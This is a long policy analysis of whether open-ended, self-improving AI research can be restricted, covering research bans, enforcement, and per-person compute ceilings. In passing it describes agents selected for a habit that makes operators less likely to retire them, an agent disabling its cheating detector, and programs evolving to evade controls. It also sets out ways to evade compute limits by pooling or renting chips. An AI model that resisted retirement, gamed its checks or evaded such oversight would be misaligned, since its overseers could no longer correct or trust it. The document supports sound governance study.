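Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search enough to make its products safe without defeating its purpose. They distinguish what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward closely matches the goal. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. The connection is looser in open-ended search, where the experimenter might want intelligence but reward survival, hoping that a rich enough contest for survival will produce intelligence. The looser the connection, the harder it is to steer the outcome by adjusting the reward.

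Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction and produced human intelligence along the way. Yet people do not try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this fortunate, since much of what people value, including justice, love and creativity, would look like waste if only reproduction counted. They conclude that a designer might even want agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them.

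This is also the best reason for caution about open-ended search. A breeder who wanted humans only for their offspring would see contraception as a complete loss of control. It turned out well by human standards, but nobody outside humanity was relying on people to keep reproducing. Evolved AI could also stop following the incentives that shaped it, in ways its makers would not want.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies. In one, researchers study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what researchers work on and what they may tell each other. The open society will probably invent more, including weapons it does not want, while the controlled one may never develop the technology it wants. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the best balance between the two.

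Particular safeguards have the same problem. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping a search close to behaviour known to be safe, or limiting how much each artifact may differ from the one before. Suppose each step may change a design by at most one unit. After 100 one-unit steps in the same direction, the design is 100 units from where it started, and after 100 in random directions it is typically about 10 units away. The limit gives people more time to inspect the results but doesn't keep the search close to what is known to be safe. A rule that no design may ever be more than five units from the starting point would keep it close, but would also prevent it from finding anything new farther away.

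Limiting surprise by capping an observer's error in predicting later artifacts would have a similar effect. The formal definition of novelty requires only that some later artifact always be harder to predict, so errors could rise to half the cap, then three quarters, then seven eighths, and the system would still count as open-ended. Safety and open-endedness are therefore compatible under the formal definition. But each advance would be smaller than the last, and the system would eventually produce little worth having.

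Sheth and colleagues describe a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, whose public collection of add-on skills grew past 5,400 while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This is good evidence that its developers grew the collection faster than they secured it. It doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable, since better testing could improve safety without reducing speed or novelty.

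Open-ended methods can also improve safety. Sheth and colleagues cite the use of these methods in red-teaming (deliberately searching for ways to make a model fail) and suggest using them to automate research into how models work internally. A ban on the methods would forbid these uses along with the dangerous ones.

### Whether a narrow rule avoids the conflict

A rule that covered only self-copying and release would avoid much of this conflict. The search would be unrestricted inside the sandbox, and people would examine and freeze the result before anyone used it. Google's engineers already work roughly this way when they decide which of AlphaEvolve's programs to adopt. The rule would also target the more dangerous case, which is evolution in an open ecosystem. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry themselves consider it more likely to end in catastrophe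 than human-controlled breeding.

But some dangerous products are information. Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes a series of scientific discoveries, one of which helps somebody create a dangerous biological agent. A ban on self-copying would not prevent this, because the discovery can leave the laboratory even if the AI system never does.

An official deciding whether to release a system would also have to rely on the behavioural tests that Müller and colleagues expect will miss rare, catastrophic failures.

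Selection can also operate where nothing makes copies. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to try to show that a population can evolve if its members differ and some last longer than others. Suppose a company runs 1,000 long-lived agents, and 10 per cent of them have picked up a habit that makes operators less likely to retire them. Each month, operators retire 20 per cent of the ordinary agents but only 5 per cent of those with the habit. After a year, about 47 per cent of the remaining agents would have the habit. A rule on replication would not apply, because none of the agents has replicated. This process is weaker than ordinary evolution because the population shrinks, in this case to about 116 agents. If the company then used the survivors as templates for new agents, the company itself would spread the habit,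 with humans approving every copy.

The conflict between control and creativity is just as strong when agents keep changing after release. Approval of the OpenClaw agent on its first day would not have covered the instructions it added at night. A regulator could require approval for every revision, but then the agent could improve only as fast as people could read its changes. If the regulator instead approved a range of small revisions in advance, enough of them could still take the agent far from its original behaviour.

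## Whether a research restriction could be enforced, and what it would cost

The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000, so a few programmers could pay for a similar search themselves. To enforce a ban, a government would have to find small projects that need no laboratory or special materials.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance with a ban on AI research. Scher, who is first author on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, considers three kinds of offender: secret state programmes, established AI companies, and academics or small groups acting alone. Most of the methods work best on the companies.

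### What each method could detect

Funding conditions work when researchers depend on one funder. A government could refuse grants for evolutionary AI, but much of the money is now private. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026) reports that start-ups working on recursive self-improvement raised over $3 billion within half a year. One of them, Recursive Superintelligence, launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million and a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. The company says that AI improving itself through "open-ended algorithms" is the fastest path to superintelligence.

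Grant conditions would not affect Recursive, but a law on investment could, and the company is easy to find. *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company put about two thirds of its money into a single contract with Amazon's cloud business. A team spending $22,000 of its own money would have no investors to question, and its bills would look like those of any small software company.

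Publication rules catch people who put their names on papers or post their code. The draft treaty would forbid publishing, teaching or funding prohibited research. American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private company discovers it. Courts have not settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works.

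Encryption is a closer comparison because it is also software. The United States classed it as a military article and restricted its export until 1996. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP still spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. A publication rule can slow researchers by preventing them from building on one another's results, but it can't remove the copies of a program that people already have. It would also deprive regulators of the papers from which they now learn what most evolutionary AI researchers are doing.

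Licensing would let inspectors into companies that apply for permission, but it would not reveal teams that never apply. Scher suggests resident auditors, like those at American nuclear power plants, along with advance registration of research plans and AI systems that screen a company's code for forbidden work. Registration works poorly for evolutionary search, because the applicant can describe the starting program and the scoring rule but not the programs the search will produce. The code screening would therefore have to continue throughout the run, and an imperfect screen would favour the variants it failed to detect.

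Officials can interview researchers only if they know who they are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and would keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing and tracking 5,000 people might be feasible, but many more people can run an evolutionary search over code, because it doesn't take the skills needed to train a leading model.

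Whistleblowers can expose projects that inspectors don't know about. Scher would offer them anonymity, asylum for their families and possibly money, like the 10 to 30 per cent of collected penalties that the US financial regulator pays informants. The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on team size. If each member independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 98 per cent for a team of 200, 33 per cent for a team of 20 and 6 per cent for a team of three. Recursive had roughly 20 people in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*, so even a company with hundreds of millions of dollars can be small enough to keep a secret.

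A company that rents out language models might notice a small team doing restricted research before the police did. AI companies already scan prompts and answers for some forbidden uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to these would be fairly easy. A team could avoid these scans by running a downloadable model on its own chips.

A criminal ban would let investigators search for evidence, such as the notes researchers usually keep of their experiments, but a court would need some reason for suspicion before issuing a warrant. Prosecutors would also have to prove the purpose of an evolutionary search. Between countries, the draft treaty allows inspections of suspected sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The council that runs the treaty must agree unanimously, and the host country then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. That is enough time for a research team to erase its disks, which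 takes minutes, though not to remove a chemical plant.

### The deterrence argument

In *Why a research ban?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they think outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms would slow research enormously, because it would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations". They concede that scientists could keep thinking about better algorithms in private and that some might share results through an underground network. Police and intelligence agencies could then concentrate on anyone who wasn't deterred.

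The 99.9 per cent is a guess, and they offer no evidence for it. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, which is ten to a hundred times what a 99.9 per cent fall would leave. He calls his figure speculative.

The argument may not need such a high figure. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it normally falls by a factor of $r$ a year, and if progress is proportional to effort, then the time for a tenfold fall when a fraction $e$ of the effort remains is

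$$t=\frac{\ln 10}{e\,\ln r}\ \text{years}.$$

| Effort remaining | Time if $r=3$ | Time if $r=60$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 21 years | 5.6 years |
| 1% | 210 years | 56 years |
| 0.1% | 2,100 years | 560 years |

On these assumptions, a ban would gain years even if a tenth of the effort continued. The true gain could be smaller, because many groups now pursue the same ideas and losing most of these groups might slow progress only a little. If progress depended on the square root of effort, leaving 10 per cent would lengthen the 2.1 years only to 6.6. The gain could also be larger, because isolated groups would struggle to build on each other's work. Nor can we predict from an average rate when somebody will have an unusually good idea.

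Deterrence should work best on research that needs large experiments. Many ideas that succeed in small tests fail at scale, and a hidden team testing its idea on thousands of chips would probably need a data centre under inspection. Scher proposes checking all training there for unfamiliar methods. But he cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

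Evolving the code around an existing model is even harder to deter, because it can produce better agents without a large training run. A better coding agent can also spread to anyone with a computer, so one team that ignores the ban could undo much of what deterring the others achieved. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hunting down underground researchers to stopping people who enrich uranium in their garages, but enrichment requires uranium, and one garage's product doesn't supply all the others.

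AI systems that do research would weaken deterrence further. Barnett thinks restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective, and Scher points out that these systems would be easy to copy and harder to detect than people. One person willing to break the law could direct many such systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the same website, that a ban today need not be particularly invasive, because cutting-edge AI requires an extraordinary number of specialised chips. That is reasonable for training the largest models, but not for a search that a few people can run at home, which the authorities could find only by watching people's computers, purchases and conversations. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government could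 keep the ban unobtrusive by accepting that some small projects would escape it.

### What earlier bans relied on

Biologists have restricted their own research before. In July 1974, leading scientists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says everyone observed it. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict rules.

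In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound the research it funded. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that critics complained that work without government money escaped them. However, *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* says the guidelines also influenced private companies that they did not bind. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a revision in December 1978 suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. The NIH relaxed the rules further in the early 1980s. The rules probably delayed the field by no more than two or three years.

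The second precedent is the US government's decision in October 2014 to pause funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous (gain-of-function research). It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. The government could enforce the pause because the researchers depended on federal grants, but it could only ask privately funded laboratories to join. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) lists the pause among several events that seem to show scientists can't regulate themselves, but argues from the history of the NIH guidelines that they can.

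Bans on cloning people have lasted longer. After the birth of Dolly the sheep was announced in 1997, many countries outlawed human reproductive cloning. Britain made it a crime in 2001, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, and the United States has no federal law against it, yet nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. But a small team can get far with similar work. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and the public learned of it only after they were born. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year.

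These restrictions depended on physical needs and visible results that evolutionary AI may not have.

| Work | What it needs | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | A biology laboratory, usually with public money | Grant reports and papers |
| More dangerous viruses | A high-containment laboratory | Grant reports and safety inspections |
| Cloning a person | Human eggs, a clinic and a woman to carry the child | A birth |
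| A small evolutionary AI search | A computer and a language model | Perhaps nothing until somebody uses the result |

The biologists also had reasons to cooperate. *Trust in Science* quotes Paul Berg, one of the organisers of Asilomar, as saying they feared a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Their moratorium lasted only about seven months, but Scher and colleagues expect that an AI ban might have to last decades. Researchers who complied could therefore not count on returning to their work. Hardly anyone had a commercial reason to clone people, but a company can sell each improvement to a coding agent.

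A secret government programme would be harder to stop than a university group. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors who might have found it. Barnett expects a similar problem with AI, since countries that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also refuse access to classified research. But he thinks so few people can advance the most capable AI that others might notice if several disappeared into a secret project.

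### Clune's defence of self-improving AI

Jeff Clune, a senior author of *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gives his reasons for continuing in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* (2026). He says he takes the risks extremely seriously and has lost sleep over them. He also says he co-founded the company Recursive Superintelligence. GV, one of its main investors, says in *Recursive Superintelligence* that four of the company's employees wrote the paper with him. Clune therefore has money and a career at stake, which is a good reason to examine his arguments carefully but doesn't make them wrong.

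Clune first argues that the benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance, provide nearly free personal education and help repair the environment. He does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so readers can't check the comparison. Specialised AI might deliver some of the same benefits, and the draft treaty would permit AI for drug discovery and medical diagnosis. The companies have so far produced little evidence for either side. In October 2026, Huxiu reported that none of the start-ups had got a self-improvement loop fully working and that Recursive had produced no verifiable results.

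Waiting could still do enormous harm if Clune is right about the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 600 million deaths, or about 7 per cent of the world's population. If only people alive today count, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 7 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent would have to believe that the delay removed most of it. But if superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the necessary reduction would be less than one point, and it would be smaller still if future generations counted. Much of the disagreement about a ban is therefore about how much good superintelligence would do and how much safer a delay would make it.

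Clune's second argument is that people will inevitably build self-improving AI, so those who care about safety should take part. This is a reasonable argument for one researcher deciding whether to resign, since others would probably carry on. It is weaker against a coordinated ban, which aims to change what the others do. Most countries that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes gave them up, although the bomb would have given them obvious advantages. AI is harder to give up because it makes money at every stage of its development.

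Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that a ban in the West would only move research to China, to other less regulated countries and into underground laboratories. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so their treaty begins with both countries. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that governments could agree on a ban because no state benefits if anyone builds a technology that nobody can control. But a government that believed it could control the technology would not be persuaded and would have a reason to cheat.

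Clune's third argument is that open-ended methods can make AI safer. He cites Rainbow Teaming, which generates many different prompts to find ones that make a model misbehave, and Automated Capability Discovery, in which one model looks for surprising abilities and failures in another. A ban could exempt such work, for example by allowing a search to vary the tests as long as the model being tested stayed the same and nobody used the results to make a more capable one.

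The exemption would be hard to police in borderline cases. Clune wants developers to use these methods to find a model's weaknesses and to fix them, and fixing them can make the model more capable. A company could also describe ordinary product development as safety research. Inspectors would need to see what the company did with the results, which is feasible at a licensed company but not in a project they don't know about.

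### What a ban could lose

A restriction could discourage artificial-life research even if the law permitted most of it. Notes accompanying the draft treaty list "fast genetic algorithms" among the fields that it might restrict later. A biologist who simulates evolution would then have to judge whether a faster method counted as progress in AI, and could perhaps go to prison for a mistake. Many would choose another subject, which would mean fewer experiments like those with Avida and Stringmol, which provide some of the best evidence of how programs evolve to evade controls. Exempting simulations that use no language model and have no outside access would protect most of this work, but regulators might then miss a new approach to AI that came from it.

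A ban would also drive out cautious and law-abiding researchers first, and those who stayed would have good reasons to hide their failures. Zhang and colleagues were able to publish the episode in which an agent disabled its cheating detector, but an illegal group that saw the same thing could not warn anyone without incriminating itself.

This loss of openness must be weighed against the reduction in research. If a ban cut evolutionary AI research to a tenth of its former level, the remaining work would have to be ten times as dangerous per unit of effort for the total danger to stay the same. A few hobbyists with rented models would probably not be ten times as dangerous as university researchers, but a military programme with its own data centre, no outside reviewers and a fear of falling behind might be.

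## How a per-person compute ceiling would be set, and the objections to it

A government that cannot find every small research project could instead limit the computing power available to all of them. The three most specific proposals set that limit at very different levels. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep only a few unmonitored chips. Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, sets limits so high that only the largest developers would come near them.

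| Proposal | Level | What it counts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Ceiling of 8 unmonitored H100s | Chips a person owns | Individuals |
| Scher and colleagues, chips | Ceiling of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites | Combined speed or memory of chips that share a site, a fast network or a job | Any owner in a member country |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | Approval above $10^{22}$ FLOP, ban above $10^{24}$ | Operations in a training run | Anyone training AI in a member country |
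| Scher and colleagues, existing models | Approval above $10^{22}$ FLOP, ban above $10^{23}$ | Operations in further training | The same |
| Aguirre, training | Reports above $10^{25}$ FLOP, ceiling of $10^{27}$ | All computation that goes into a model | Companies that create or host models, not their users |
| Aguirre, running | Reports above $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, ceiling of $10^{20}$ | Speed at which a model runs | The same |

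The two training ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would have prohibited it, while Aguirre would not even have required a report. His ceiling was higher than the training compute of any model that existed when he wrote. He says in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid "self-replicating and evolving systems" outright, but none of his main provisions does this.

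Scher and colleagues set a lower ceiling for existing models because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty could not take them back, but it might stop people from making large improvements to them.

### Limiting the work or the hardware

A per-person compute ceiling could limit either the total computation a person uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the speed of their hardware. A FLOP cap requires someone to track each person's usage. A hardware cap doesn't require tracking, but it slows every computation, including harmless ones.

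Under a FLOP cap on training, a film studio can own thousands of chips for rendering animation, as long as it doesn't train a large model on them. The regulator therefore has to find out what the chips have been used for. A hardware cap only requires the regulator to count chips, but then even the film studio needs permission to own them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any sufficiently large cluster that its owner could set up for AI, whatever the owner used it for.

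The draft uses both kinds of limit because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Inspectors can enforce the FLOP limits at declared sites, where they can see what is running. They can't see what is running elsewhere, so the hardware limit is meant to make an illegal training run impractically slow.

How slow depends on utilisation, which is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves in practice. At 40 per cent utilisation, $N$ H100s working at 16-bit precision complete $C$ operations in

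$$t=\frac{C}{0.4\times 989\times 10^{12}\times N}\ \text{seconds}.$$

| H100s | $10^{22}$ FLOP | $10^{23}$ FLOP | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 days | 1 year | 10 years | 10,000 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 800 | 9 hours | 4 days | 37 days | 100 years |
| 80,000 | 5 minutes | 53 minutes | 9 hours | 1 year |

Eight H100s therefore do about $10^{23}$ FLOP a year. Sixteen, the most that the draft treaty allows outside declared sites, would take 18 days to reach the level that requires approval and about five years to reach the level at which new models are banned. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

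The hardware limit gives much weaker protection against illegal improvements to existing models, because someone could simply wait for sixteen chips to reach that ceiling. This would take six months, or 73 days on Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

Even five years may be less of a deterrent than it seems. Hardly anyone would start a five-year training run today, because a competitor who started three years later with better chips and methods would finish first. If a treaty stopped progress in chips and methods, starting later would no longer bring this advantage, and a patient group would lose little by starting at once.

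A regulator could use the same formula to set the chip limit, after deciding how much training is dangerous and how many years an unmonitored group should need to reach that level. For $10^{24}$ FLOP and five years, the limit is 16 H100s. With the same five years, it would be fewer than two chips if $10^{23}$ FLOP were already dangerous, and could be 16,000 if nothing below $10^{27}$ were. People who disagree about the right number of chips therefore mostly disagree about how much training is dangerous.

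Scher and colleagues also chose 16 for practical reasons. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals owned that many, and nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old games consoles. A much lower limit would be harder to enforce, since small clusters are hard to find. They acknowledge that the limit might have to fall to eight.

### Pooling and renting

Suppose 100 people each own eight H100s, the limit Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Each person obeys the law and would need about ten years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP alone. If they connect their 800 chips and lose no time sending data between them, they would reach it in 37 days. Ordinary internet connections would slow them down, but even if they took ten times as long, they would finish in about a year.

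A per-person limit therefore needs a rule about when several people's chips count as one set. The draft treaty has such a rule, described earlier, which also forbids owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring. The network speed in the definition is higher than homes and ordinary offices have, so the rule would not cover neighbours who only share an internet connection. The limit on memory is meant to make it harder to spread training across many small sites. These rules may not be enough. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) praises the draft but says it dealt insufficiently with the threat of such training.

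People could also evade the limit without connecting anything. A rich person could buy eight chips in the name of each of 100 employees, so the law would have to count chips by who controls them. If each person had a yearly FLOP allowance, ten people could take turns training one model, each adding $10^{23}$ operations, for a total of $10^{24}$. The regulator would therefore have to keep a total for each model as well as for each person. Aguirre's limit counts all the computation that has gone into a model.

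Renting makes ownership matter even less. At an assumed $3 an hour per H100, someone who owned no chips could rent 800 for 37 days for about $2.1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares would limit only unmonitored chips, so their proposal works if every company that rents out large amounts of computing power checks what its customers do with it, but the limit on ownership achieves little if some companies don't.

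American export law had this gap until November 2026. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but it had advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026.

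BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, which ChinaTalk estimates at roughly 760 H100s.

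The rule also has to deal with pooling. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, and considers where a customer's ultimate parent company is based. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected data centres, for separate jobs, would seem to stay below the limit. ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States and doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce it at all. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently assuming it needed one.

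This rule requires a licence for particular foreign companies rather than capping what everyone may use. But a worldwide limit per person would need to apply the same system to every customer of every data centre.

### Thresholds already in law

The best-known compute levels in law are thresholds that a developer may cross. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, a level the 800 pooled chips would reach in about a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, lists the duties that follow, none of which limits how much compute the company may use. The company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and protect the model against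 cyberattacks.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies. By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models would soon cross the existing threshold, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. If governments object to a threshold that only imposes duties, they would probably object much more to the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose, which is ten times lower.

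President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, or more than $10^{23}$ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on taking office through Executive Order 14148. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes both orders and defends compute thresholds as a filter for identifying models that regulators should examine more closely.

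A compute threshold that is good enough for deciding which developers must do paperwork may not be good enough for a ceiling, because a ceiling that is too low stops harmless models from being built instead of just giving their developers unnecessary paperwork. Evidence that larger models tend to be more dangerous can justify the paperwork, but a ban also needs evidence that models above the ceiling are dangerous enough to give up.

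### The case for a low ceiling

Yudkowsky and Soares justify a low limit by comparing the two possible mistakes. If the limit is too low, a few people make less progress on interesting projects. These people could afford a ninth H100, bringing the total cost of their chips to at least $270,000. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that if the limit is too high, "everyone dies". They conclude that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

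An invented example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that lowering the limit from 16 chips to eight costs 50,000 people $10,000 a year each, or $500 million in total. Count human extinction as the loss of eight billion lives worth $1 million each, a low figure by the standards of government safety rules. The lower limit is then worth having if it reduces the yearly chance of extinction by more than

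$$\frac{5\times10^{8}}{8\times10^{15}}\approx 6\times10^{-8},$$

or about one in 16 million.

The argument's weakness is that it provides no stopping point. Somebody who accepts it for eight chips could use it again to argue for four, then one, then none. Stopping at eight requires a reason to think that the last few chips add almost no danger, or that taking them away would cause much bigger problems, for example because so many people would resist. Yudkowsky and Soares offer eight only as an example and do not defend the number. Nor can anyone measure a change of one in 16 million in the chance of extinction, so the calculation will convince only people who already fear AI, since others will think the probability is invented.

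### Nobody knows where the danger begins

Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, and suggests hitting the brakes. This uncertainty is a good reason to set the ceiling well below any amount of training that might be dangerous, but AI developers may already have passed that amount. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds says that $10^{20}$ FLOP might be enough to build superintelligence. One H100 at full speed does that much in 28 hours. The reader adds that a limit this low would be very impractical to enforce, so a plan should not depend on enforcing it.

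Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many improvements made after the main training run raise performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some raise it more than a twentyfold increase would. Some small models are also dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that normally looks for molecules with low toxicity, to look for toxic ones instead, it generated tens of thousands of possible poisons within six hours. A general ceiling low enough to stop tools like that would stop almost everything else too.

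The link between training compute and ability has weakened further since developers began using more compute while a model works on a question. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds mainly for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, a much more modest purpose than marking a permanent boundary between safe and dangerous AI. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges these uncertainties and notes that experts have not settled exactly how to count operations.

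Scher and colleagues reply that they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training it, whereas developers can estimate the compute in advance. The draft treaty also provides a way to correct mistakes in the limits. If delay would be a security risk, the head of its technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days. The change would then lapse unless the United States and China both approved it.

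OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Companies would not cross a limit until researchers had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. A developer could measure perplexity repeatedly during training and stop when the model reached the limit, so the limit would still apply if a better method got there with less compute. But perplexity measures only prediction, and a model can become much better at carrying out long tasks without predicting text any better. Pachocki has not proposed a number either, so his limit, like a compute ceiling, would require finding the level at which models become dangerous.

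### Researchers and small companies

An advantage of high thresholds over low ceilings is that they do not restrict universities and small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this among the main reasons for using compute in law, since only rich developers can afford the largest training runs. It reports that two models had passed $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2017 and that more than 200 had by the time it was written.

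The approval level in the draft treaty is ten times lower still. A run of $10^{22}$ FLOP takes one H100 about 7,000 hours, which would cost about $21,000 at $3 an hour. Many university projects could pay for that. Under the draft, the researchers would have to submit all their code and give officials access to all their training data. They could use only methods on an approved list, and they could not begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both agreed in writing. These requirements would inconvenience a company with a billion-dollar budget, but they might prevent a doctoral student with three years of funding from running the experiment at all.

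A per-site limit can also be unfair to people who share a site. A university department with 200 researchers in one building would have the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents as a hobbyist at home, unless it put its chips in a declared facility.

Scher and colleagues reply that training below $10^{22}$ FLOP would need no approval. They add that officials could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and that some of these could go above the normal ceiling. Owners whose chips had to move into a monitored data centre could still use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

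These replies are convincing for hobbyists, who rarely need $10^{22}$ operations, and for companies building self-driving cars. They are less convincing for researchers who want to try unfamiliar methods, because these would not be on the approved list. Scher and colleagues want that restriction, since an unfamiliar method could be the breakthrough they fear. The loss to research is therefore partly intended, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely one thinks such a breakthrough is.

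### Who keeps the large data centres

The draft treaty would cap unmonitored chips, but private companies could keep their large data centres if they accepted monitoring. They could also go on selling access to models they had already trained, while a new company could not train a competing model of the same size. The treaty might therefore protect existing companies from competition, even though it was proposed because those companies were racing to build superintelligence.

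Some tiered proposals would concentrate AI development even more. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes plans that forbid everyone except a single multinational consortium from training above an upper level. The draft treaty would create a similar imbalance between countries, because its governing council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A Brazilian university would need both countries' approval for a medium-sized experiment, and Brazil would have no vote.

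Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence and "perhaps 1-10 individuals" to control it. They say the two-country council reflects who leads in AI and that other powerful states could join it. Keep the Future Human adds that hardware limits don't dictate who develops AI software, so they are compatible with public or decentralised projects.

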